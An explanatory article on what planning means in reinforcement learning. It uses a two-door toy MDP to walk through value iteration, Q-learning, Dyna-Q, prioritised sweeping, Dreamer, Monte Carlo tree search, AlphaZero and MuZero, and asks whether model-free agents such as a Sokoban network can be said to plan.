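# What planning means in reinforcement learning, and whether model-free agents plan

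## The decision problem and the terms model, policy and value function

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how a program can learn to act from rewards. The program, called the agent, takes an action that changes its surroundings, called the environment, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many rounds, the agent comes to favour actions that bring in more reward in the long run. In ordinary speech, planning means working out what to do before doing it. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that learns purely by trial and error can also plan, partly because they use the word to mean different things.

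In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box sits on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner loses the level. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argued that this forces human players to plan ahead, and reported that agents with no means of predicting what their actions would do solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion steps of training. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network built from standard parts on reward alone, and it solved 99% of test levels.

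Few researchers dispute that this network behaves as if it plans, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe a consensus on the point. Researchers disagree about what the behaviour amounts to. Guez and colleagues note that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, which would exclude their agent whatever problems it solved, and they chose to judge it by its behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, thought behaviour answered only part of the question, since many learned rules of thumb might produce the same play. They looked for plans inside the network and report finding them. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, saw planning-like behaviour in a different agent, which forages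 for food and water, and described the finding as contrary to common assumptions.

Much of this depends on what "model", "policy" and "value function" mean, and all three are defined in terms of the same formal decision problem.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has five ingredients:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions open to the agent in each state;
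- transition probabilities, p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- rewards, the numbers that come back after each action;
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the present state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future. A full view of a Sokoban board meets this condition, because how the boxes got where they are doesn't affect where they can go next. The foraging agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 squares in an arena of 96 by 96, so its current view may leave out the lake it drank from a minute ago. Such an agent has to rely on its history, the record of what it has seen and done so far.

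In one small MDP, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to room A and the right door to room B. Each room has two exits, and taking an exit ends the episode, which is one complete run through the problem. Nothing is random.

| State | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | left | room A | 0 |
| Hall | right | room B | 0 |
| Room A | one exit | end | 4 |
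| Room A | other exit | end | 1 |
| Room B | one exit | end | 10 |
| Room B | other exit | end | 2 |

The discount factor is 0.9. The best route is to go right and then take the exit that pays 10.

Nothing that happens in the hall itself favours the right door, since entering either room pays 0. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to prefer one door to the other. What the agent should care about is the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

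G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. In the hall, every route takes two steps, so the discount reduces all four payoffs by the same proportion and cannot change which is best. It would affect the comparison if a long corridor led to room B.

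### Policies and value functions

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as a map from the agent's history and task to a probability distribution over actions. If the agent sees the full state and already knows its environment, the state can replace the history. In an unfamiliar environment, the history is useful even if the agent sees the full state, because it shows how the environment responds to actions.

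Both versions specify a policy's inputs and outputs, but not how the outputs are computed. A table with three rows (hall: right; room A: the exit with reward 4; room B: the exit with reward 10) is a policy. So is a chess program that examines millions of positions before each move. We therefore can't infer whether an agent plans, in any sense of the word, from the fact that it follows a policy.

A value function estimates future reward. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and carries on from there. Both depend on how the agent will behave later. For example, Room B has a low value for an agent that always leaves it through the exit with a reward of 2, and that agent would do better to go left and collect 4. The optimal value functions, V\* and Q\*, give the expected return if the agent makes the best possible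 choices from then on.

The two forms differ in what an agent needs in order to act on them. Suppose the agent in the hall has an accurate V. It then knows that being in room B is worth more than being in room A. That does not yet tell it which door to take, because V attaches numbers to places and the agent has to choose an action. It must also be able to predict that "right" leads to B. In symbols, an agent that holds V picks the action with the largest value of

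Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r is the reward that comes with each. The transition probabilities p stand in the middle of the formula, and without them the agent cannot compute it.

With Q, the agent picks the action with the largest Q(s, a), here the larger of the values for "left" and "right". It doesn't need to know that rooms A and B exist, because Q already includes the one-step prediction. But Q needs a bigger table, with six entries for this building (one for each state-action pair) where V needs three.

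An agent can learn either function without a model by acting, recording the returns that follow each state or choice, and averaging them. It needs a model only to choose actions by V. If it never tries the right door, it has no returns to average for that choice, so it has to keep trying actions that look inferior.

Many agents learn a policy directly and use V only in training. The policy chooses actions, V predicts the return, and training makes an action more likely when the return exceeds the prediction and less likely when it falls short. Researchers call this arrangement actor-critic, and Guez and colleagues used it for Sokoban. Because the agent does not use V to choose actions, it does not need to predict what each action would lead to.

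A table can store the policy or value for three states, but not for chess, which has too many positions for any program to store, or for Sokoban, where each new level brings a new layout. In these domains, a network computes the policy or value from the state and has to generalise to states it has not met. Guez and colleagues explain that such domains seem to call for planning because a simple network will struggle to output accurate values across so many arrangements, whereas a planner can work out the values it needs by searching from the current position. The 99% result is surprising for this reason.

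### Models, and agents without them

A model is anything that predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. The table of the hall and its rooms is a model because each row lists the next state and reward for one state and action. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics of the MDP. "Reversible" means that an agent can use the model to predict the result of going left, then return to the same starting state and predict the result of going right. It doesn't mean running time backwards. In the real environment, an agent that has pushed a Sokoban box into a corner cannot go back and see how another move would have turned out.

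Models differ in what they return:

- A distribution model gives every possible outcome with its probability. For the throw of two dice it would list the eleven possible totals and the chance of each.
- A sample model gives one outcome, drawn according to those probabilities. It throws the dice and reports a total. Programmers often find a sample model much easier to write, since simulating a process can be simple where calculating all its odds is not.
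- An expectation model gives the average next state.

The slides of McGill University's *Model-Based RL* lecture note that, in general, an agent cannot feed an expectation model's output back in to predict a further step, because averaging blurs the prediction. If a faulty door led to room A half the time and to room B the other half, the average would be a spot in the wall between them. Averaging does no harm when the value function is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the state's features. In the hall, where nothing is random, all of these models would give the same answer.

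Some agents are given a model and others have to learn one. The rules of chess or Go are a complete model of how the board changes, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is given those rules. When nobody can write the rules down, the agent must estimate them from experience, as the older method Dyna does. One reason to learn a model, according to McGill University, is that the rewards in a problem may change while its layout stays the same, and an agent that has learned the layout will still know it.

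"World model" is a newer and looser term. Bush and colleagues use it for the kind of predictor described above. Zhu finds that others apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. By that last definition, almost every competent agent has a model, so the claim that planning requires one would exclude very few agents. The argument over Sokoban matters only if "model" keeps its narrower sense of a predictor of next states and rewards.

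Model-based methods use an explicit model, given or learned, during training or when choosing actions. Model-free methods train the agent on the rewards it experiences, without an explicit model. A method can be model-free for only part of a problem. For example, a learner that knows how its own move will change the board but cannot predict the opponent's reply has a model of the game's rules but is model-free with respect to the opponent.

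"Model-free" describes how an agent was built and trained, and an agent that is model-free in this sense may still contain something like a model. Representing where its actions lead might help a network earn reward, even if its training doesn't explicitly require it to do so. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the weights of a Sokoban network with model-free training encode part of a transition model.

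### Four meanings of planning

Even current sources define planning differently. For McGill University it is any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, while in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* it is simulation from the current state in order to choose an action. Bush and colleagues remark that the word has many meanings in reinforcement learning. At least four are in use:

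- Planning can be the computation of a policy from a model, by a procedure such as value iteration or Dyna, often long before the agent reaches the state where the policy will matter.
- It can be look-ahead at the moment of choice, where the agent starts from its present state, predicts where its actions would lead, and picks one.
- It can be foresight in behaviour, so that an agent plans if it acts with proper regard for distant consequences, whatever mechanism is responsible.
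- It can be a process inside a network that forms possible courses of action, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them guide the choice, even though nobody built a planner into the network.

These usages differ on three questions, one of which is whether planning needs a model. Most older definitions require one, whereas Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict the consequences of future actions, by any method.

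Another question is whether behaviour is enough evidence of planning. Guez and colleagues test for planning only through behaviour, so a critic can always reply that some mechanism requiring less computation would have passed the same tests.

The last question is whether a stored answer counts as planning. The three-row policy for the hall sends the agent along the best route every time, and the agent does no look-ahead when it consults the table. One could call that table a plan, or say that any planning ended once the table was filled in. Guez and colleagues raise a harder case, a network that has learned from examples to reproduce a planner's choices almost perfectly. They ask whether a definition of planning should exclude such a network. Theirs would not, because they judge agents by behaviour.

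## Planning as computing a policy from a model

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, defines planning as any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy. McGill University teaches this definition, as does Machado's University of Alberta course, *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL*. The agent doesn't have to be facing a decision while the computation runs. Suppose someone used the table of the hall and its rooms the night before to work out that the agent should go right and take the exit with a reward of 10. That would be planning, even if the agent only followed the instructions the next morning.

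The definition covers two kinds of search. State-space planning searches through the states of the problem for a good policy or a path to a goal, and assigns values to states along the way. Plan-space planning searches through whole plans, changing one into another and keeping the changes that help. In the building, a plan-space planner might start with "left, then the first exit", which has a return of 3.6 (the reward of 4, discounted once). Changing "left" to "right" raises the return to 9, and no further change improves it. Evolutionary methods, which make random variations on the best candidates so far, are a form of plan-space planning. So is partial-order planning, which leaves the order of some steps open. For example, a traveller has to pack and buy a ticket before leaving, but can do either first.

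The textbook sets plan-space methods aside because they are difficult to apply efficiently when outcomes are random. Part of the difficulty is that a fixed list of actions is no help if, say, a door jams and leaves the agent in a state the list didn't allow for. A policy would still give the agent an action there, because it covers every state.

### Value iteration

The return has a structure that state-space planners exploit. Take γ out of every term after the first and it becomes

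G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …),

where the bracket is just the return from the next state onwards. So the value of a state depends on the next reward and the value of whatever state follows. For an agent that always makes the best available choice, this gives

V\*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV\*(s′)].

This is the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman, who coined the term "dynamic programming" for methods that compute the values of states from one another. Each state has one equation and one unknown, its value. For a finite problem with γ below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The "max" makes them nonlinear, so a program can't solve them by ordinary linear algebra.

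Value iteration solves them by turning the equation into an instruction. The program starts with any guess at V, goes through every state, and replaces each value with the right-hand side of the equation, worked out from the current guess. One pass through all the states is a sweep. In the building, starting from zero, the sweeps give these values:

| | Hall | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
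| After one sweep | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| After two sweeps | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| After three sweeps | 9 | 4 | 10 |

In the first sweep, the program sets the value of each room to the reward of its best exit. The hall stays at 0, because going through either door gives no reward and the guess for both rooms was still 0. In the second sweep, the program compares 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the left door with 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the right, and sets the hall to the larger value. The third sweep changes nothing, so the program stops. The policy is the action that gave the maximum in each state, which is right in the hall and the better exit in each room.

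Two sweeps are enough here because no route is longer than two steps. In problems where the agent can return to earlier states, value iteration approaches the answer without quite reaching it. Each sweep multiplies the worst error by at most γ, because the calculation uses the old guess only after multiplying it by γ. With γ at 0.9, twenty-two sweeps cut the worst error to less than a tenth of its original size. In practice, programmers stop once a sweep makes only tiny changes.

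Sweeps take a lot of computation when there are many states. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and a computer that updated a million of them every second would need about three million years to finish one sweep. But the updates don't have to come in sweeps. If the program had updated the two rooms first and used their new values immediately, it would have computed the hall's value correctly in a single pass.

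### One update for learning and planning

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, needs only a transition that has happened: the agent was in s, took a, received r and arrived in s′. It then adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the right-hand side of a Bellman equation with one observed outcome in place of the sum over all possible outcomes. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target, and when α is 1, the target replaces the old estimate.

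The best argument for the textbook's view starts from the fact that the Q-learning update doesn't depend on whether the transition really happened. A program can pick a state and action at random, ask a sample model for a reward and a next state, and apply the same formula to the result. By the textbook's definition, the program is then planning, and it converges on the best policy for the model under the same conditions in which ordinary Q-learning converges on the best policy for the real environment. According to Machado, planning and learning both center on estimating value functions, but planning uses simulated experience and learning uses real experience.

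McGill University calls this an unusual view. Its appeal is that planning needs no separate machinery, because almost any learning algorithm becomes a planning algorithm when a model supplies its data. Value iteration fits this view, and so does tree search, which makes similar updates starting from the current state and then usually discards the results. On this account, state-space planners differ only in the kind of updates they make, the order of those updates, and how long they keep the results.

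On this view, planning can also proceed in very small steps. A full update, like those in value iteration, considers every possible next state, so with 1,000 equally likely next states it takes about 1,000 times as much computation as an update from one sample. If the values of the next states are already correct, 100 samples cut the initial error to about a tenth, with a tenth of the computation of the full update. In a large problem, a program usually does better to make rough improvements to many states than exact ones to a few, and it can stop at any time with a usable policy.

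### Dyna

An agent that learns and plans with the same update can do both at once. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a class of agents called Dyna that do this, in a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. One version, Dyna-AHC, learned a navigation task by trial and error while it built a model of the area and planned routes with it. The version that textbooks now teach is Dyna-Q, which repeats five steps:

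1. The agent looks at its current state and chooses an action, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.
2. It takes the action and observes the reward and the next state.
3. It applies the Q-learning update to this real transition.
4. It records in its model that this action, in this state, led to this reward and this next state.
5. It then does the following n times: pick at random a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, look up the recorded outcome, and apply the Q-learning update to it.

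The first three steps are ordinary Q-learning, and the fifth is planning. The model in step 4 assumes that the environment is deterministic and stores only the last outcome seen for each state and action, so it is very close to a plain memory of past transitions.

The standard demonstration is a maze with 47 squares, in which only reaching the goal earns a reward. The agent took about 1,700 steps to reach the goal the first time, whatever the value of n, the number of planning updates per real step. After that, the agent took about 25 episodes to get close to its best performance with n at 0, about five with n at 5, and three with n at 50. The agent without planning was slowest even though the experimenters had tuned its settings to suit it.

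The gap arises because one-step Q-learning carries value back by only one square per episode at this stage. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning has therefore learned only the last step into the goal. The agent with fifty planning updates has by then worked out good moves for a large part of the maze, even though it is still wandering near the start.

Improving values for many states between decisions, as this kind of planning does, is called background planning. Decision-time planning starts over from each state the agent reaches to choose one action.

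### When a reward changes

The difference between learning and background planning is easiest to see when the world changes. Suppose an agent has learned the correct Q for all six choices in the building, and the best exit in room B then drops from 10 to 0. The other exits are unchanged, so the best route is now left, which is worth 3.6. Going right is worth at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. We set α to 1 and ignore random exploration.

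On its first trip after the change, a Q-learning agent goes right. On entering room B, it updates the right door's value, which stays at 9 because its value for the old exit is still 10. It takes that exit, receives 0, and corrects the exit's value to 0. The episode ends with the right door's value still at 9, so the agent goes right again on the second trip. On entering room B, it now values the best exit at 2, so it lowers the right door's value to 1.8. On the third trip, it compares 3.6 for the left door with 1.8 for the right and goes left.

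A Dyna-Q agent starts in the same way, but after it receives 0 at the exit and corrects that value, it replays transitions from its model. Replaying the move from the hall through the right door into room B lowers the right door's value to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent's preference in the hall therefore changes before it returns there, and it goes left on the second trip.

| | Q-learning: left / right | Dyna-Q: left / right |
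|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.6 / 9 | 3.6 / 9 |
| After one trip into B | 3.6 / 9 | 3.6 / 1.8 |
| After two trips into B | 3.6 / 1.8 | no second trip |

The gap widens as the problem grows. If a corridor of five squares separated the hall from room B, Q-learning would need seven trips, since each trip corrects one more step of the route. Dyna-Q would still need one if it replayed enough. A lower learning rate also slows Q-learning more than Dyna-Q. With α at 0.5 in the original building, Q-learning needs four trips, while Dyna-Q can repeat the same updates from its model until the values settle.

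The number of replays matters because Dyna-Q picks transitions at random. The model holds six, and only the move through the right door is useful to replay at this point. With five replays after the bad exit, the chance of drawing that move at least once is about 60%. With fifty, the agent would miss it about once in 9,000 times.

The trip count alone does not prove that an agent has a model. A model-free learner could update the value of the hall's choice from the whole return of the episode, instead of from the estimated value of the next room. After one trip it would set the right door's value to 0 and go left, as quickly as Dyna-Q. But 0 is the wrong value, since room B still has an exit with a reward of 2. If that reward were 5, going right would still be the best choice, at 4.5 against 3.6, but this learner would go left. Dyna-Q would go back to room B and take the other exit, because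 its model lets it combine a new fact about one exit with old facts about the rest of the building.

### Choosing what to update

Most updates in random replay are wasted. After the change in room B, replaying the two exits of room A alters nothing, and Dyna-Q needs six draws on average to draw the one transition that matters. Prioritised sweeping, which two pairs of researchers developed independently and published in 1993, works backwards from what has changed. The agent keeps a queue of state-action pairs, ordered by how much an update would change each pair's value. It updates the pair at the front, finds the recorded pairs that lead to that pair's state, and queues those whose values would now change by more than a small threshold.

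In the building, the exit that has dropped to 0 enters the queue first, with a priority of 10. After the agent corrects it, the right door enters the queue because it leads into room B in the model. Its priority is 7.2 (9 minus 1.8). The agent corrects that too. Nothing leads into the hall, so the queue is empty and planning stops after two updates. In maze experiments presented by McGill University, where both methods made at most five updates per real step, prioritised sweeping often found the best solution 5 to 10 times faster than Dyna-Q.

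Planning can also work forwards. Trajectory sampling starts from a state where the agent might begin, follows the current policy through the model, and updates the states it visits. This lets the agent ignore states it would never reach. In an experiment on 200 randomly generated problems, reported in McGill University's slides, this focus sped up early progress but could slow progress in the long run, because the program kept returning to common states whose values were already right.

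### When the model is wrong

Planning from a wrong model tends to produce a bad policy, and more planning doesn't help. The agent discovers the mistake sooner if the model is too optimistic, because the policy then leads it to the place where the model is wrong. For example, the agent expected a reward of 10 from the exit in room B, went there, and got 0.

A model that is too pessimistic can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose the reward at the poor exit in room A rises from 1 to 20. The model still predicts 1, so every replay favors the right door, and the agent has no reason to go left and discover the change. In one maze experiment, a shorter path to the goal opened after 3,000 steps, but Dyna-Q never switched to it. Its model didn't include the new path, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to find the path by exploring.

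Dyna-Q+ gives the agent an incentive to retry transitions it has not tried recently. During planning, it treats a transition that the agent has not tried for τ steps as if its reward were r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant. With κ at 0.1, a transition untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 10. Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut, but it keeps testing transitions that have not changed, and it does not always work. Machado presents the results under the heading "Dyna-Q+ Sometimes Works" and then shows harder cases.

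The main argument for learning directly from real experience is that errors in a model cannot affect a direct method. Direct methods are also simpler, but indirect methods make fuller use of limited experience. This trade-off is practical, and the textbook's definition of planning does not imply that either kind of method is better.

### Dreamer

Dyna-Q stores its model and its values in tables, which limits it to small problems. Dreamer applies the same idea with neural networks. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that Dreamer's third generation, using one configuration, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. The paper describes it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks.

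*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes Dreamer's three networks. The world model compresses what the agent sees into a short internal code and learns to predict, from that code and an action, the next code, the reward, and whether the episode will continue. The critic estimates the return from an internal state, and the actor is the policy.

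Training repeats a cycle. The agent plays and stores its experience, and the world model learns from the stored data. Then, starting from states in that data, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts what would follow for 16 steps. The program scores each imagined action by combining the predicted rewards with the critic's estimate of later rewards. It then adjusts the actor as in the actor-critic training that Guez and colleagues used for Sokoban, but uses imagined experience instead of real experience. The critic learns mostly from imagined trajectories and partly from real ones.

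Sixteen steps is a short time in Minecraft. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, the first 16 steps would contribute only about 5% of the return. The critic therefore has to account for most of the future reward.

*DiffDreamer* (2026), which trains controllers for small four-rotor drones, still takes Dreamer as the representative framework for model-based reinforcement learning. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data. Its reinforcement learning took place inside the world model. By the textbook's definition, this is a particularly pure case of planning, because the policy improved through a model without any new trial and error in the game.

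When it plays, however, Dreamer chooses actions by sampling from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, likewise describes the Dreamer family as training a policy in imagination "rather than planning at each step". Both sources use "planning" here in the narrower sense of computation done when choosing an action, although the 2023 paper also describes the world model as enabling planning.

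### Does looking up an answer count?

Value iteration can run once on one computer, and the resulting table can be loaded onto a robot that contains no model. Under the textbook definition, this computation would count as planning. But the robot only looks up answers in the table, and many people would find it odd to say that it plans.

The definition applies to the computation, wherever and whenever it happens, so it doesn't imply that the robot is planning as it moves. Sutton's 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action, and learning methods as "compiling planning results". His *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming*, from the same year, presents reactive execution as an advantage because the agent can act with minimal delay, however much search the problem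 requires, while planning continues to improve its policy.

Another argument against restricting "planning" to computation at the moment of choice is that whether an agent plans could then depend on which of two tables its programmer saved. An agent that stores V needs its model to choose a door, and an agent that stores Q does not, yet the two always make the same choice. The textbook treats the first agent's one-step calculation as the simplest, almost degenerate, case of decision-time planning, so under the restricted definition only the first agent would plan.

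That argument works well for one-step calculations but less well for long ones, where looking up an answer and working it out take very different amounts of time and can give different results when something changes. The reply also applies only while planning continues. A Dyna-Q agent adjusts to the change in room B after one trip because it keeps replaying. If its programmer had frozen the table before the change, the agent would go right and collect 0 on every trip afterward. So the textbook's definition supports calling a frozen policy the product of planning, but it gives no reason to say that the agent using it plans.

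### Does the definition rule out model-free agents?

The definition also seems to rule out planning by model-free agents, since planning takes a model as input and model-free training has none. Yet model-free training may produce exactly the same Q-values as planning. Suppose one agent learns Q by walking through the real building until it has tried all six choices, and another learns it from an accurate model without moving. Both end up with 3.6 and 9 for the doors, 4 and 1 for the exits of room A, and 10 and 2 for those of room B. By the textbook's definition, only the second agent planned, even though the two tables are identical. Foresight in behaviour doesn't show that an agent planned in this sense either, because a program that learns tic-tac-toe by trial and error can learn to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, with no model of that opponent.

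Defenders of the definition can answer that how an agent arrived at its table has practical consequences. The first agent had to take the bad exits to learn that they were bad, which is harmless in a toy building but not for a drone that might crash. Dreamer 4 could improve its policy without playing because it learned from a model instead. When a reward changes, the agent with a model can also work out the consequences for choices it has not revisited.

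This answer concerns training methods and does not rule out planning by a trained network. The textbook does not require that a programmer supply the model or keep it separate from the policy. If a network developed a model during model-free training and used it to improve its choice of move, that computation would meet the definition, even though the training did not. Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that a Sokoban network's weights encode part of a transition model is therefore relevant, but it would not by itself show that the network plans, because a network could encode where a pushed box will go without using that information to choose its moves.

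## Planning as look-ahead at the moment of choice

Many researchers in deep reinforcement learning use "planning" only in the narrower sense of look-ahead at the moment of choice. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based Search*, describe planning as selecting an action by looking ahead. Bush and colleagues note that the field usually also requires the agent to do this by interacting with an explicit world model.

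### The case for planning from the current state

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, estimates that chess has about 10⁴⁷ states and shogi, its Japanese relative, about 10⁷¹. A computer that would need three million years for one sweep of backgammon's states would need 10²⁷ times as long for chess. But a player meets only a few dozen positions in a game and needs a good move only in those.

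Silver and Barreto formalize this by showing that, to choose well in a state s, an agent only has to solve the local problem, which consists of the states it can reach from s. Once a chess game has come down to a king and rook against a king, no position with a pawn or a knight can arise again, so the local problem is tiny compared with the whole game. Early in the game the local problem is much larger, so the order in which the program examines the reachable states matters a great deal. Josiah Hanna, in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes the benefit as focusing memory and computation on the current state and the next decision.

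*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that planning from the current state also lets an agent adapt quickly if its model is accurate. When the best exit in room B dropped to 0, the Dyna-Q agent had to replay transitions before it preferred the left door. An agent that looks two steps ahead through a corrected model would go left at once, because it has no stored values to revise.

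Decision-time planning requires computation at every decision, which a drone in flight may not have time for. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares it with background planning on problems that require fast responses. In their classical forms, decision-time planning did worse than background planning, but in their modern forms it could do as well or better, both when the agent was still learning a task and when it had to transfer what it had learned to another.

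### Monte Carlo tree search

The simplest way to look ahead is to try each action in the model and compare the results. A rollout algorithm does this by simulating many runs of each action from the current state, following a fixed policy after that action, and picking the action with the highest average return (Rhodes, 2020). The fixed policy can be crude. If it chooses exits at random, going left in the building averages 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 and going right averages 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent correctly goes right.

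A crude policy can also lead the agent to the wrong choice. If the poor exit in room B gave a reward of −10 instead of 2, the random runs through that room would average 0, and the agent would go left, although going right and taking the good exit would still be worth 9. The program needs to detect that one exit is much better than the other and stop including the poor one in the average.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, does this by keeping a record of what it has tried. The record is a tree, with the current state at the root and a branch for each action. Every branch stores how often the search has taken it, N(s, a), and the average return that followed, Q(s, a). The program builds the tree through repeated simulations, each with four phases:

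1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branch at each state until it takes one that it has not tried before.
2. Expansion. It asks the model where that action leads and adds the new state to the tree.
3. Evaluation. It estimates the value of the new state. The classical version plays out a rollout from there, whereas AlphaZero and its successors ask a neural network.
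4. Backup. It carries the estimate back up the path, adding rewards and applying the discount, and updates N and Q for every branch on the way.

"Most promising" needs a definition, because a search that always followed the highest average would never return to a branch that started badly. AlphaZero's family of programs uses a rule called PUCT, which picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

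P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network's policy gives to action a before any search, and N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in s. The second term is a bonus for actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. An action's bonus shrinks as the search visits that action and grows slowly as it visits others. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, set c to 1.25 plus a logarithmic term that stays close to 0 until N(s) reaches the thousands.

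We can apply the rule to the building, dividing every reward by 10 to put values between 0 and 1. The exits then give rewards of 0.4 and 0.1 in room A, and 1 and 0.2 in room B. Suppose the network is poorly trained and assigns priors of 0.6 to the left door, 0.4 to the right door and 0.5 to each exit, and estimates the value of each room as 0.3. We break ties in favor of the action listed first in the building's table, which is the better exit in each room.

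| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path | Return at the hall | Visits, left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left, room A is new | 0.27 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.645 | 0.500 | left, exit paying 0.4 | 0.36 | 2 / 0 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.707 | right, room B is new | 0.27 | 2 / 1 |
| 4 | 0.748 | 0.703 | left, exit paying 0.4 | 0.36 | 3 / 1 |
| 5 | 0.705 | 0.770 | right, exit paying 1 | 0.90 | 3 / 2 |
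| 6 | 0.749 | 0.958 | right, exit paying 1 | 0.90 | 3 / 3 |
| 7 | 0.789 | 0.996 | right, exit paying 1 | 0.90 | 3 / 4 |
| 8 | 0.826 | 1.007 | right, exit paying 1 | 0.90 | 3 / 5 |

In the first simulation, the program adds room A to the tree and backs up the network's estimate of 0.3, discounted to 0.27. In the second, the left door scores 0.27 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.645, which beats 0.5 for the untried right door, so the program goes left again and reaches an exit. By the third, the right door's bonus has grown enough for the program to try it. The program finds the exit with reward 1 in the fifth simulation. From then on, every simulation goes through the right door, and its average climbs towards 0.9. The program finally chooses the right door because it has more visits, although the network gave the left door a higher probability and room B too low a value.

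The scaling matters because PUCT adds a return to a bonus built from probabilities. With the original rewards of 4 and 10, the left door's average would be so much larger than the bonus that the search would go left more than fifty times before trying the right door. We can divide by 10 here because we know the largest reward. In games where it isn't known in advance, Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale Q by the lowest and highest values found so far in the search tree.

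### How AlphaZero trains on its own search

AlphaZero uses this search to play chess, shogi and Go, starting from only the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position and returns move probabilities p and an expected outcome v. The program plays against itself, running the search at each turn and choosing moves according to the visit counts.

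The same visit counts then serve as training data. In the building, the search turned a prior of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right into visit shares of 3/8 and 5/8, which make a better policy than the one the network started with. AlphaZero adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's shares, written π, and its value estimate moves towards z, the result of the finished game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win). The quantity it minimises is

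(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. A better network guides the next search to better moves, which provides better targets for training. The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same design.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It lost no games in a 100-game match played at one minute a move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's success with far fewer positions to its network, which concentrates the search on promising lines.

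AlphaZero's search is planning by both definitions so far. It looks ahead from the current position to choose a move, and it uses a model, the rules of the game, to compute an improved policy. If the program discarded the chosen move and kept only the training target, the search would still be planning by the textbook's definition but not by the narrower one.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learns a model in place of the rules, and Schrittwieser and colleagues built that model from three functions:

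- The representation function turns the recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

The search is the same as before, with hidden states in place of board positions. In each simulation, the program applies the dynamics function once to add a new state to the tree and the prediction function once to evaluate it.

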